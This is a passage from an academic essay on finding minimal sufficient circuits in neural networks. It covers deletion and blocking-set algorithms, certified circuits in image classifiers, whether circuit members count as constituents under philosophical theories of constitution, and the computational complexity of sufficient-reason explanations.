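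The problem also arises outside XOR. They also describe a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing either ReLU neuron alone changes the output, but removing both does not. If the network has m such pairs, removing any one component changes the output, so deletion keeps all 2m + 1 hidden components when one would be enough.

Weaker guarantees take fewer checks. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks. It removes half of an ordered list of components, then more if the rest is still faithful and fewer if not, until it finds a component whose removal makes the remaining circuit unfaithful. One pass of deletion takes n checks. Repeating the passes until nothing changes guarantees local minimality, but can take on the order of n² checks. More checks do not always give a smaller circuit. If the binary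 search goes through the XOR network from v₆ to v₁, it first removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, and after one more check it returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}. This circuit is smaller than the one deletion finds because the search happens to remove a pair of twins in one step.

In language models too, adding components to a sufficient circuit often makes it insufficient. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) added random attention heads and MLP blocks to circuits that had passed a sufficiency test. The enlarged circuits failed the same test in 83% of trials on Qwen3-1.7B and in 56% on the larger Qwen3-8B, where most failures were by a small margin. The original circuits are only locally minimal, or "1-minimal", so they may contain smaller sufficient circuits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses a solver to check a circuit on 1,280 fixed prompts, also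 does not claim that the circuit is minimal overall. It calls an edge necessary only relative to zero patching and to the rest of the retained circuit.

### Absent components as conditions

The XOR network also complicates the comparison between minimal circuits and prime implicants. Let pᵢ be 1 if the component vᵢ is present and 0 if it is absent, and consider the function that returns 1 when the resulting circuit is faithful. Adding or removing any one of v₁ to v₅ makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Every prime implicant of this function must therefore state, for each of these five components, whether it is present. There are eight:

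- four in which v₁ is present and each pair of twins is either complete or missing;
- four in which v₁ is absent and exactly one member of each pair is present.

The minimal circuit {v₁} corresponds to p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ ¬p₃ ∧ ¬p₄ ∧ ¬p₅. The presence of v₁ is not an implicant by itself, since v₁ together with v₂ gives the wrong output. The other four components must be silent for {v₁} to be sufficient.

Only one of the eight prime implicants, p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ p₄ ∧ p₅, does not require any component to be absent. It is the circuit at which deletion gets stuck. So the smallest circuit that works has one component, but guaranteeing success by presence alone takes five. If absences are allowed, no two of the eight conditions can hold together, so none is redundant, and a redundancy-free disjunction must include them all. For each of the five components, four disjuncts then require its presence and the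 other four require its absence. This follows from the definitions, but Hadad and colleagues do not analyse their example in these terms.

### When adding a component is harmless

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under certain conditions. The test has to combine both kinds of robustness. A circuit passes if it stays within δ of the full network for every input in a region Z, whichever replacement values a second region Z′ supplies. The test is monotonic if

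- Z′ includes all of Z;
- the activations over Z′ are closed under concatenation. That is, if some components take certain values on one input in Z′, and other components take certain values on another, then a single input in Z′ produces both sets of values.

A single pass of deletion then returns a minimal circuit.

To see why, suppose we add a component c to a circuit that passes. While c was outside, the circuit had to pass with c set to every value it takes on inputs in Z′. Now c computes its own value from an input in Z. Since Z′ includes Z, the earlier test covered this value, and closure ensures that it did so in combination with whatever values the remaining outside components take. The larger circuit therefore cannot produce any output that the test of the smaller one did not cover.

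The XOR network meets the first condition if Z and Z′ both contain all four inputs, but not the second, because its twins always have equal values and only 4 of the 32 combinations of values for v₁ to v₅ ever occur. When the replacement values all come from one other input, v₂ and v₃ still cancel out, so {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. If v₁ to v₅ could each take either value independently when outside the circuit, leaving out any one of them could reverse the output. The test would then be monotonic, but the only minimal circuit would be {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which deletion would find in one pass.

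Closure is very hard to satisfy in a network with several layers. In a plain feedforward network, the activations of one layer determine those of the next. Suppose we take the first layer's activations from one input and the second layer's from another. A single input can produce both only if the second layer has the same activations on the two original inputs. So if the candidates include all of one layer and part of the next, closure requires that part to stay constant throughout Z′. All four networks in the experiments have at least two successive layers of candidates. Hadad and colleagues do not discuss this consequence or report checking whether closure holds. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that their circuits are minimal. The circuits may still be minimal, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary.

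One way to repair the guarantee would be to let each outside component vary independently over a range that includes every value it could take inside a circuit. The argument for monotonicity would then work for any number of layers. But the circuit would have to withstand combinations of activations that the network never produces, which can make the circuit much larger, as the XOR network shows.

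### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to search for a minimum circuit. A set of components is a blocking set if every circuit that lacks all of them is unfaithful. When faithfulness is monotonic, a single check can identify a blocking set, because a set is blocking exactly when the full network is unfaithful without it. Blocking sets correspond to necessary reasons for inputs. The minimum circuits are the smallest sets that contain at least one component from every blocking set (the minimum hitting sets).

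The algorithm starts with sets of size t = 1:

1. Remove each set of t components from the full network in turn, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set.
2. Record the sets whose removal makes the network unfaithful.
3. Compute a smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every recorded set.
4. If this hitting set is a faithful circuit, return it. Otherwise increase t by one and repeat.

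Suppose four neurons contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1 to a total that must reach 4. The minimal blocking sets are then the same as the necessary reasons in the four-feature model, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The algorithm finds no blocking sets at t = 1. At t = 2 it finds the two pairs and proposes {1}, which hits both but contributes only 3. At t = 3 it adds {2, 3, 4}, so the smallest hitting sets now have two members. One of these is {1, 2}, which contributes 5 and is therefore a minimum circuit.

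If the analyst stops the algorithm early, the size of the latest hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of a minimum circuit. The checks for a given t are independent, so they can run in parallel, but their number grows quickly. With 34 components, there are 6,579 sets of at most three.

The guarantee fails without monotonicity. In the XOR network with zero patching, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network. The algorithm would record five blocking sets of one component each and return {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as a minimum circuit. But {v₂} is not a blocking set, because {v₁} is faithful without it. The smallest true blocking sets are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}, and their minimal hitting sets are the five minimal circuits.

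The duality therefore holds under the full definition, but we then have to examine every circuit that avoids a set before we can call that set blocking. Tsui and colleagues describe an equivalent remedy, which counts a set as sufficient if any of its subsets passes the test. This makes sufficiency monotonic and leaves the minimal sets unchanged, but checking a set then requires searching its subsets.

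### Experiments on four image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on networks for MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and on TaxiNet, which estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway.

| Network | Layers | Candidate components | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons | 34 neurons | 10,479 |
| GTSRB | Convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, then fully connected layers of 128 and 43 neurons | 48 filters | about 273,000 |
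| CIFAR-10 | A convolutional layer of 8 filters and two residual blocks of 32, then fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons | 72 filters | about 112,000 or 214,000 |
| TaxiNet | Two convolutional layers of 4 filters, then fully connected layers of 20, 10 and 1 neurons | 8 filters | about 117,000 |

They give a parameter count only for the MNIST network, and the others follow from the layer sizes. The CIFAR-10 network has two possible totals because its last residual block is listed as producing 1,024 numbers, but the next layer is listed as taking 2,048. The searches were smaller than these counts suggest. In the traffic-sign network, only about 5,100 of the parameters are in the 48 filters. The rest are in fully connected layers, which the search always keeps.

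Each circuit had to account for three images that the network handled correctly, all from the same class or, for TaxiNet, all of runways. There were 100 such groups for each network except GTSRB, which had 129. In the input-robustness experiment, components outside the circuit were set to zero. A circuit was faithful if its score for the correct class, or its estimate for TaxiNet, stayed within δ of the full network's. The baseline ran the same deletion algorithm but compared outputs only on the three images. The verifier then checked whether the baseline's circuits were faithful throughout small balls around those images.

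| Network | Sampled: size, time | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 filters, 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons, 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 filters, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 filters, 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 filters, 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, which the method guarantees by removing a component only when the verifier proves that the rest is still faithful. The informative results are that most sampled circuits were not robust and that robustness usually took only a few more components. On MNIST, the certified circuits had on average 4.1 neurons that the sampled ones lacked, and were missing 0.8 that the sampled ones had.

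As with VeriX, time limits may have left unnecessary components in the certified circuits. Hadad and colleagues limited the verifier's search to 45 seconds per check, and on CIFAR-10 the total time averaged about 41 seconds per filter.

The small difference in size also depends on the settings. When an MNIST circuit only had to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones. With the original requirement and balls five times as wide, no sampled circuit was robust, and the certified circuits averaged 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Doubling the radius for TaxiNet left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

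A second experiment compared patching values. It kept the inputs fixed, and the replacement activations could come from any image in a small ball around the original.

| Network | Zero-patched: size, robust | Mean-patched: size, robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 filters, 46.4% | 64.1 filters, 33.3% | 65.6 filters, 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 neurons, 58.0% | 19.2 neurons, 55.7% | 17.0 neurons, 715 s |
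| GTSRB | 32.6 filters, 38.0% | 33.4 filters, 40.5% | 34.3 filters, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters, 57.1% | 5.4 filters, 63.3% | 5.4 filters, 176 s |

These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out (31% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MNIST).

On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others because the certified test is not stricter in every respect. Zero patching removes a component's entire contribution, whereas an activation taken from a nearly identical image is usually close to the original one. Halving the radius reduced the certified circuits from 17.0 to 11.3 neurons, and increasing it fivefold raised them to 23.2. At a radius of zero, every replacement would equal the original activation, and the empty circuit would pass. Patching robustness over a small ball therefore shows which components have to respond to small changes in the image. A component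 that contributes the same large amount to the output throughout the ball can be left out of the circuit.

The last experiment required both kinds of robustness at once and compared the search methods on 50 single MNIST images. Binary search was the fastest but returned the largest circuits, and deletion found smaller ones. Hadad and colleagues ran the blocking-set algorithm on sets of up to three neurons, with 14 checks in parallel. It was the slowest method, but some of its hitting sets passed the test as circuits. Hadad and colleagues excluded one image for which a method had returned the empty circuit.

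No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the blocking sets, and deletion sometimes reached the bound. If the test is monotonic, those circuits have the minimum size. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the test is monotonic. In the XOR network with zero patching, deletion and the blocking-set algorithm also agree on a size of five components, although one component is enough.

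## Whether a minimal sufficient circuit is a set of constituents

No published work seems to apply the regularity theory of constitution to artificial neural networks. We therefore have to reconstruct the arguments for and against counting the members of a minimal circuit as constituents, using definitions that philosophers and computer scientists wrote for other purposes. The table compares Harbecke's three clauses with a sufficient reason and a certified circuit.

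| Harbecke's clause | Sufficient reason for one output | Minimal circuit certified over a region |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimally sufficient | Met | Met for the chosen region, tolerance and replacement values |
| 2. One disjunct in a complete, redundancy-free disjunction | Needs the reasons for other inputs as well | At most one disjunct |
| 3. Same place and time as the behaviour | Not met | Roughly met |

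Sufficient reasons fail clause 3 because the input has its values before the network computes anything. If we collect the sufficient reasons for an output and remove the redundant ones, the result resembles Baumgartner and Falk's regularity theory of causation, with input values as causes.

Components meet the requirement of a shared place better, although "place" needs some interpretation. Neurons are numbers that a processor computes, and the processor may store two layers in the same memory at different moments. Position in the network's graph is the natural substitute for physical location. A circuit that runs from the input to the output then occupies the same part of the graph as the behaviour, provided we don't count idle components alongside it as part of the behaviour.

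A sufficient reason for one output is too narrow to support a claim about types. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified are also too narrow, because they support claims only about the neighbourhoods of three images, not about how the network recognises traffic signs in general.

Clause 2 requires a complete list of alternatives. For one trained network, these are its other minimal circuits, such as the five in the XOR example. For a behaviour like reading digits in general, the list would also have to include other networks and human brains. We can complete the list only if we restrict the behaviour to one network.

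Minimality also covers only part of what philosophers expect of constituents. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter list three features they consider uncontroversial. A phenomenon cannot change unless its constituents do, constituents are parts of the phenomenon in space and time, and a part that makes no difference under any circumstances is not a constituent. They cite Harbecke and Couch for spelling out the third in terms of minimal sufficiency and necessity.

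### Presence or activation

A regularity connects things that vary. In an intact network, every component is present on every run, so its presence doesn't vary. If the behaviour is the network's usual output, it also occurs on every run. The empty set of components is then sufficient for the behaviour, and every component is redundant. A component's presence can vary, and so make a difference, only if an analyst sometimes removes it, which suggests that a circuit test belongs to an interventionist theory rather than a regularity theory.

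A regularity theorist can answer that a run with a patched neuron is a real event, which may exhibit regularities like any other. Harbecke's own example is an experiment in which researchers gave people oxytocin, so he does not object to interventions as evidence. But a network that nobody has patched has no such runs, and it would be odd if its neurons became constituents only once someone tested them. The theorist could appeal to possible runs, which the network's equations determine in advance. The theory would then be about what would happen under interventions, and would differ little from its rival.

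Another answer is to use activations instead of presence, because activations already vary from input to input. We can test this on the network that detects whether a and b match, in which h₁ is active when both are 1 and h₂ is active when both are 0. We add a later neuron g = h₁ + h₂, which passes the result to the output, and a neuron d, which computes the same value as h₁ but has no outgoing connections.

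| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | d | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four activations are each minimally sufficient for an output of 1: h₁=1, h₂=1, d=1 and g=1. They form three redundancy-free disjunctions:

- g=1
- h₁=1 or h₂=1
- d=1 or h₂=1

A plain feedforward network has several sufficient sets for each output because each complete layer determines everything after it. A network with 50 hidden layers has at least one such set in each hidden layer.

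This conflicts with clause 3, under which the behaviour can't extend beyond the parts that realise it. If the behaviour runs through both hidden layers, a condition confined to one layer is too small. But if we combine h₁=1 with g=1, the condition is no longer minimal, because either is enough alone. No set of activations in this network satisfies both clauses. We could take one layer at a time, as Harbecke's "mechanism slices" suggest. That would make h₁, h₂ and g constituents, but we would also have to divide the behaviour into stages.

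The neuron d is a worse problem because it has no effect on anything, yet the table of activations does not distinguish it from h₁. Recording more inputs would not help, because the two neurons have the same activation on every input. We can tell them apart by looking at the connections, or by setting h₁ to 0 while keeping d at 1 and watching the output fall to 0.

Presence handles both problems correctly. With zero patching, the minimal circuit for the input 1, 1 is {h₁, g}, which spans both layers and leaves out d. So the activation reply avoids the objection about presence, but it picks out the wrong parts unless we add patched runs to the data. A certified circuit can support a claim about constituents under clause 1 only if the regularities include what happens under intervention.

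### Interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues start from interventions. In their revised account, a phenomenon is a process that leads from an input to an output, and its constituents lie causally between the two. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To establish that a neuron in the worm is a constituent, it is enough to show that:

- if we inhibit the neuron and touch the head, the worm's response changes or disappears;
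- if we stimulate the neuron directly, the worm backs away;
- if we touch the head and the worm backs away, the neuron becomes active;
- the activity in these experiments is of the same kind and in overlapping ranges.

They call this the "matched interlevel experiments" criterion. All four conditions have counterparts in a neural network. An analyst can patch a component to remove its contribution, set an activation to produce the behaviour, and record what the component does on an ordinary run. Replacement values that the component takes naturally fit the matching condition better.

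*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a stimulation experiment. Small language models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Yavuz ran the models on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. In Qwen3-1.7B, this made the answer begin with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. However, the selected neurons are not specific to the intermediate name, because copying their values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably.

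A circuit test, unlike all of these experiments, removes everything outside the circuit at once and checks whether the behaviour survives. The equivalent for the worm would be to remove every cell not on a list and then touch its head.

The difference matters when a mechanism has backups. Craver and colleagues point out that either human kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood, and that both normally do. Removing one has no visible effect, so the inhibiting experiment misses that kidney's role. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a paper on language models, notes the same problem in circuits, where a component may affect the behaviour only after the analyst has disabled the main circuit.

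The deletion algorithm would remove the first kidney it tried and keep the other, which would then be indispensable. The resulting set is minimal and sufficient, but it omits an organ that did half the filtering. The complete list of minimal sets includes both kidneys, each as a disjunct. Craver and colleagues suggest that Mackie's INUS conditions, as Couch and Harbecke use them, may help with redundant mechanisms, but add that nobody has yet worked out how to combine these conditions with their own account, which concerns individual occurrences rather than types.

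Craver and colleagues' other hard case is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle, but the bracket doesn't respond to pedalling and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. They still count it as a constituent, and say every mechanism they know of depends on stable structures of this sort.

Yavuz seems to have found such structures in Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right option by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation of 0.12. A minimal circuit would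 probably include at least some of these neurons under zero patching but could leave them all out under resampling.

Whole components may play a similar role. Li and Subramani examined the components shared by circuits for different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Most were MLP blocks, and the few attention heads had general-purpose roles.

On Craver and colleagues' view, a certified circuit is useful but incomplete evidence that its members are constituents. A circuit for a single input is acceptable because their account is about individual occurrences. The analyst would still want to stimulate the circuit's members and record them on ordinary runs. Components left out of the circuit may or may not be constituents, because the criterion is sufficient for being a constituent but not necessary.

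### Objections to causal betweenness

Baumgartner and Casini object that the new criterion gives no way to rule out non-constituents. Craver's original theory was meant to separate good explanations from bad ones by identifying all the constituents and nothing else, which the new criterion cannot do. They also argue that the criterion makes constitution a kind of causation. The phenomenon is the way the worm's outputs depend on its inputs. Touching the worm's head changes only an input, and changing the phenomenon itself would mean rewiring the worm. The corresponding change in a neural network would be to edit the weights.

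They distinguish three readings of "causally between", all of which they reject:

- On the path reading, a constituent lies on some causal path from input to output. Two of the three experiments would be enough to show this, and the matching condition would have no purpose. In a densely connected network, nearly every neuron would be a constituent of nearly every behaviour.
- On the process reading, influence must actually be able to travel along the path. Suppose a part responds to the input only in some circumstances, and the output responds to the part only in others. Experiments in different circumstances could all succeed even though no influence ever gets through.
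- On the modulation reading, constituents also include standing conditions like the bracket. But gravity and moderate temperatures are standing conditions too, so every phenomenon would have an enormous number of constituents.

The last two difficulties are less serious for a trained network. ReLU neurons often block influence, because other parts of the input can hold them at zero. But an analyst can keep the circumstances fixed by using the same two inputs throughout. If the output on the first input changes when one component is given the value it has on the second input, influence can pass through that component. As for standing conditions, the network's graph already limits the candidates to its own components. Baumgartner and Casini say that Craver and colleagues cannot use such a limit, because they dropped the requirement that constituents be parts of some larger entity.

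### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini first set out their alternative, the No De-Coupling theory, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017). The theory builds on the objection to Craver's original test. Because a whole and its parts are not cause and effect, whatever changes the phenomenon must also change some constituent by a separate path. If nobody can break this coupling between the phenomenon and its parts, the best explanation is that the parts constitute the phenomenon.

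In the current version, a constituent is a member of a set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** the members' activity is part of the phenomenon in space and time.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon, among the variables under study, also affects at least one member.
- **Minimality:** the coupling fails if any member is dropped.
- **No De-Coupling:** the coupling survives whatever further variables researchers add.

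Suppose a single layer has four neurons that contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1 to a total that must reach 4 for the behaviour to occur. An analyst can overwrite any neuron alone, and in some setting of the others, doing so changes whether the total reaches 4. If that is enough to make each neuron a cause of the behaviour, the coupled set must contain all four.

A narrower reading counts only changes that would disrupt the intact network. The coupled set must then share a member with every blocking set, and the minimal sets that do so are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, which are exactly the minimal circuits. Baumgartner and Casini's concept of cause fits the broader reading, but their statement that the two kidneys may belong to different sets fits the narrower one. All four neurons are constituents on both readings, so a certified circuit such as {1, 2} would contain only constituents but would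 leave out the other two.

The kind of certification also matters. If a circuit is patching-robust, any change within the certified range that moves the output beyond the tolerance must also affect the circuit, which is close to what Coupling requires. Zero patching does not guarantee this. In the XOR network, {v₁} is faithful when the other components are set to zero, but in the intact network reversing v₂ alone reverses the output without changing v₁.

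Baumgartner and Casini think that No De-Coupling can only be confirmed inductively, by trying to break the coupling and failing. A network has an advantage over a brain here because its variables are all known and a verifier can rule out a range of changes at once.

Layers also pose a problem for this theory. In a plain feedforward network, nothing can alter the output without altering either the last hidden layer or the final weights. If the behaviour is the output value and the weights are fixed, the last hidden layer is coupled to it even without the earlier layers, so Minimality excludes them. Baumgartner and Casini could reply that the output is an effect of the neurons and not a whole that contains them. The analyst would then have to define the behaviour as something that spans the entire computation and specify which internal changes count as changes in it.

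Constitution may also have nothing left to explain in a neural network. In the 2017 paper, Baumgartner and Casini concede that a purely causal model can always account for the experimental data. In biology, such a model would leave the unbreakable coupling between a phenomenon and its constituents unexplained, but the equations that connect a network's neurons already explain why the output never changes unless the neurons do.

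The theories disagree about three awkward kinds of component. In the table, the first two verdicts in each of the last two rows follow what the philosophers say about kidneys and brackets. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Theory | Either of two active backups | Constant neuron the output depends on | Idle duplicate such as d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity theory, presence with zero patching | Yes, in separate disjuncts | Yes | No |
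| Regularity theory, activations on ordinary runs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal betweenness | Yes, but experiments may miss it | Yes, but experiments may miss it | No |
| No De-Coupling | Yes | No | No |

Baumgartner and Casini exclude the bracket because nothing that changes the pedalling also changes the bracket. They also suspect, without arguing the point in detail, that Harbecke's theory doesn't make constitution properly non-causal, because its definition follows the analysis of causation so closely. Minimal circuits give this suspicion some support, because the same procedure finds both minimal sets of inputs, which are causes, and minimal sets of components. Only the analyst's choice of candidates distinguishes the two results.

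### Many circuits for one network

All these theories allow a behaviour to have more than one minimal circuit, but researchers usually report just one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability research single out a unique explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They looked for circuits and then for algorithms that describe them, and they also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that implement them.

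Neither direction led to a unique answer. In one case, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could fit several algorithms. But a perfect circuit need not be minimal, so the 85 circuits are not 85 disjuncts. In the six-component XOR network, for example, only five of the 16 faithful circuits are minimal.

Yavuz looked for the same kind of ambiguity in language models that had not been built to have it. For each two-step question, he tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons to see which were enough to make the model prefer the intermediate name.

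| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preference | Size of the smallest sufficient subset | Of these, questions with two sufficient subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a narrow margin and 4 of the 13 with a wide one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Where he found none, there could still be alternatives outside the 12 neurons. The subsets he found are sufficient to push an otherwise intact model towards a different answer, so they are not circuits for the right answer. They do show that when disabling or overwriting a group of neurons reveals that the group matters, other groups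 may matter too.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect many circuits. If the edges' contributions to an output roughly add up, different sets of edges can reach nearly the same total. Twenty edges have over a million subsets. If all the totals lie between 0 and 100, that range contains only 10,000 intervals of width 0.01, so many subsets must fall in the same one. When the network's decision has some margin, subsets with nearly equal totals give the same answer. The paper proves, under assumptions about local linearity, that faithful circuits with little overlap exist for the same task. Some of these circuits may match the network only because their sums happen to agree, so a match is weak evidence that a circuit's members produce the output in the intact network.

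One response is to accept the disjunction, since alternatives are to be expected on the regularity theory. *ApproxBrain* (2026) similarly treats sufficiency as a property of a family of subsets. It examines a walking simulator based on a map of real neural connections. Earlier work had published a circuit of 148 neurons for this simulator. The circuit was sufficient at the published tolerance, but deleting any one or two of its neurons made it insufficient. Other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons were sufficient only at a looser tolerance. The number of disjuncts therefore depends partly on how exact the match has to be.

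Clause 2 was designed for cases where different mechanisms realise the same phenomenon on different occasions. In a network, however, two minimal circuits may both be running on the same input, like a pair of kidneys. If we accept the disjunction, we know that either circuit would be enough without the other, but not how much each contributed.

A second response is to add criteria. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose judging explanations by virtues taken from the philosophy of science, partly because two research groups had given inconsistent explanations of the same model. The virtues they consider most important for choosing between rival explanations are simplicity, success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was made, and being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity.

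These virtues do not always help identify constituents. The five minimal circuits in the XOR network all work on every possible input, so new data cannot favour one over another. {v₁} is the simplest because it has the fewest parts, but reversing any one of the other four components that matter would still reverse the intact network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the virtues as signs of truth, whereas Mierau and colleagues think the choice between equally good models is partly pragmatic. The pragmatic view is more convincing in this example, because the simplest circuit is simple only when the analyst has silenced everything else.

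The remaining response is to give up uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic version, which requires only that an explanation help to predict or control the network. Another version counts equivalent explanations as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a criterion for this equivalence and proves that it can be described in terms of similarity between networks' internal representations. This second version may be enough for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses. But two circuits can carry out the same algorithm with different neurons, and a theory of constitution still has to determine which of those neurons are constituents.

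## How hard the computations are

The deletion algorithm needs only one check per feature, but each check may have to confirm that the output stays the same across an enormous number of inputs. Complexity theory describes how the time a check takes grows with the size of the problem. Its standard results concern worst cases, so they cover the hardest networks as well as typical ones.

### Kinds of question

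Theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. They also group problems by the form of the question.

| Class | Form of the question | Example for a network with binary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| P | Any question that a fast algorithm can answer | Is the output 1 on this input? |
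| NP | Is there an x that passes a fast test? | Is the output 1 on at least one input? |
| coNP | Does every x pass a fast test? | Is the output 1 on every input? |
| Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Is there an x such that every y passes a fast test? | Can we fix some of the inputs so that the output is 1 whatever the others are? |
| #P | How many x pass a fast test? | On how many inputs is the output 1? |

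A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a formula true, where each clause joins three literals with "or". Nearly all theorists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. Most also believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than both NP and coNP, and that #P is harder still.

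An NP-hard problem may be manageable if the difficulty comes from a quantity that stays small in practice. Suppose we want to find a clique, a set of k people who all know one another, in a group of n people. A group of 1,000 people contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many to try. An algorithm that took 2ᵏ × n steps would need only about a million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n. Finding a clique of size k is complete for a class called W[1], and theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem is in FPT.

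### Sufficient reasons for one input

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with binary inputs: multilayer perceptrons, which are feedforward networks with ReLU neurons; perceptrons, such as the four-feature model, which have no hidden layers; and decision diagrams that never test the same variable twice on one path.

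| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| If we fix some features, how many of the possible inputs give an output of 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

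The second question is whether *there is* a set S of at most k features such that, *for every* z, f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x). These two different quantifiers put it at the second level. Even if we are given a set S, we can't test it quickly, because with n binary features there may be 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ways to fill in the rest. The third question also involves choosing a set and then some values, but both choices use "there is", so they merge into one and the question stays in NP.

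Simpler models remove one or both quantifiers. A perceptron is additive, so we can rank its features and check only the worst case. In a decision diagram, a quick search for a path to the other output replaces "for every z", but we still have to choose S.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a minimum sufficient reason is easy for a single linear model but Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a group of linear models that vote. Explaining such a group is intractable even when it has two members.

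Clause 1 of Harbecke's definition requires a minimal set, not a minimum one, so the second-level result does not apply to it directly. Deletion finds a minimal set with one coNP check per feature. No algorithm can find one in polynomial time for every neural network unless P = NP, because the minimal reason is the empty set exactly when the network gives the same output on every input, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a particular feature belongs to at least one minimal reason brings back the second quantifier, because we would need to find a set that is sufficient with the feature and insufficient without it.

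Settling for a set close to the minimum size does not make the problem much easier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) covers ReLU networks with real-valued inputs and reasons that must hold throughout a region around the input. With n features, finding a set guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the minimum size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any ε > 0. For scale, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the square root of 784 is 28. If the features outside the set all take one fixed baseline value instead, finding a minimum set is only NP-complete, because there is only one completion to check.

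### Reasons with exceptions

A probabilistic sufficient reason, which allows exceptions, can be shorter than an ordinary one but is harder to find. Bassan and colleagues report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that Wäldchen and co-authors were the first to study this problem's complexity, in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021). Wäldchen's group proved that the problem is NPᴾᴾ-hard for classifiers written as conjunctions of clauses, and the result extends to neural networks. PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of all x pass a fast test. The NPᴾᴾ question is therefore whether there is a set for which *enough* completions give the same output, so it requires counting completions instead of checking that all of them agree.

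The deletion algorithm can also fail when exceptions are allowed. Suppose a function returns 1 unless x is 1 and y is 0, and the input is x=1, y=1. Each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we require the output to stay 1 with a probability of at least 70%.

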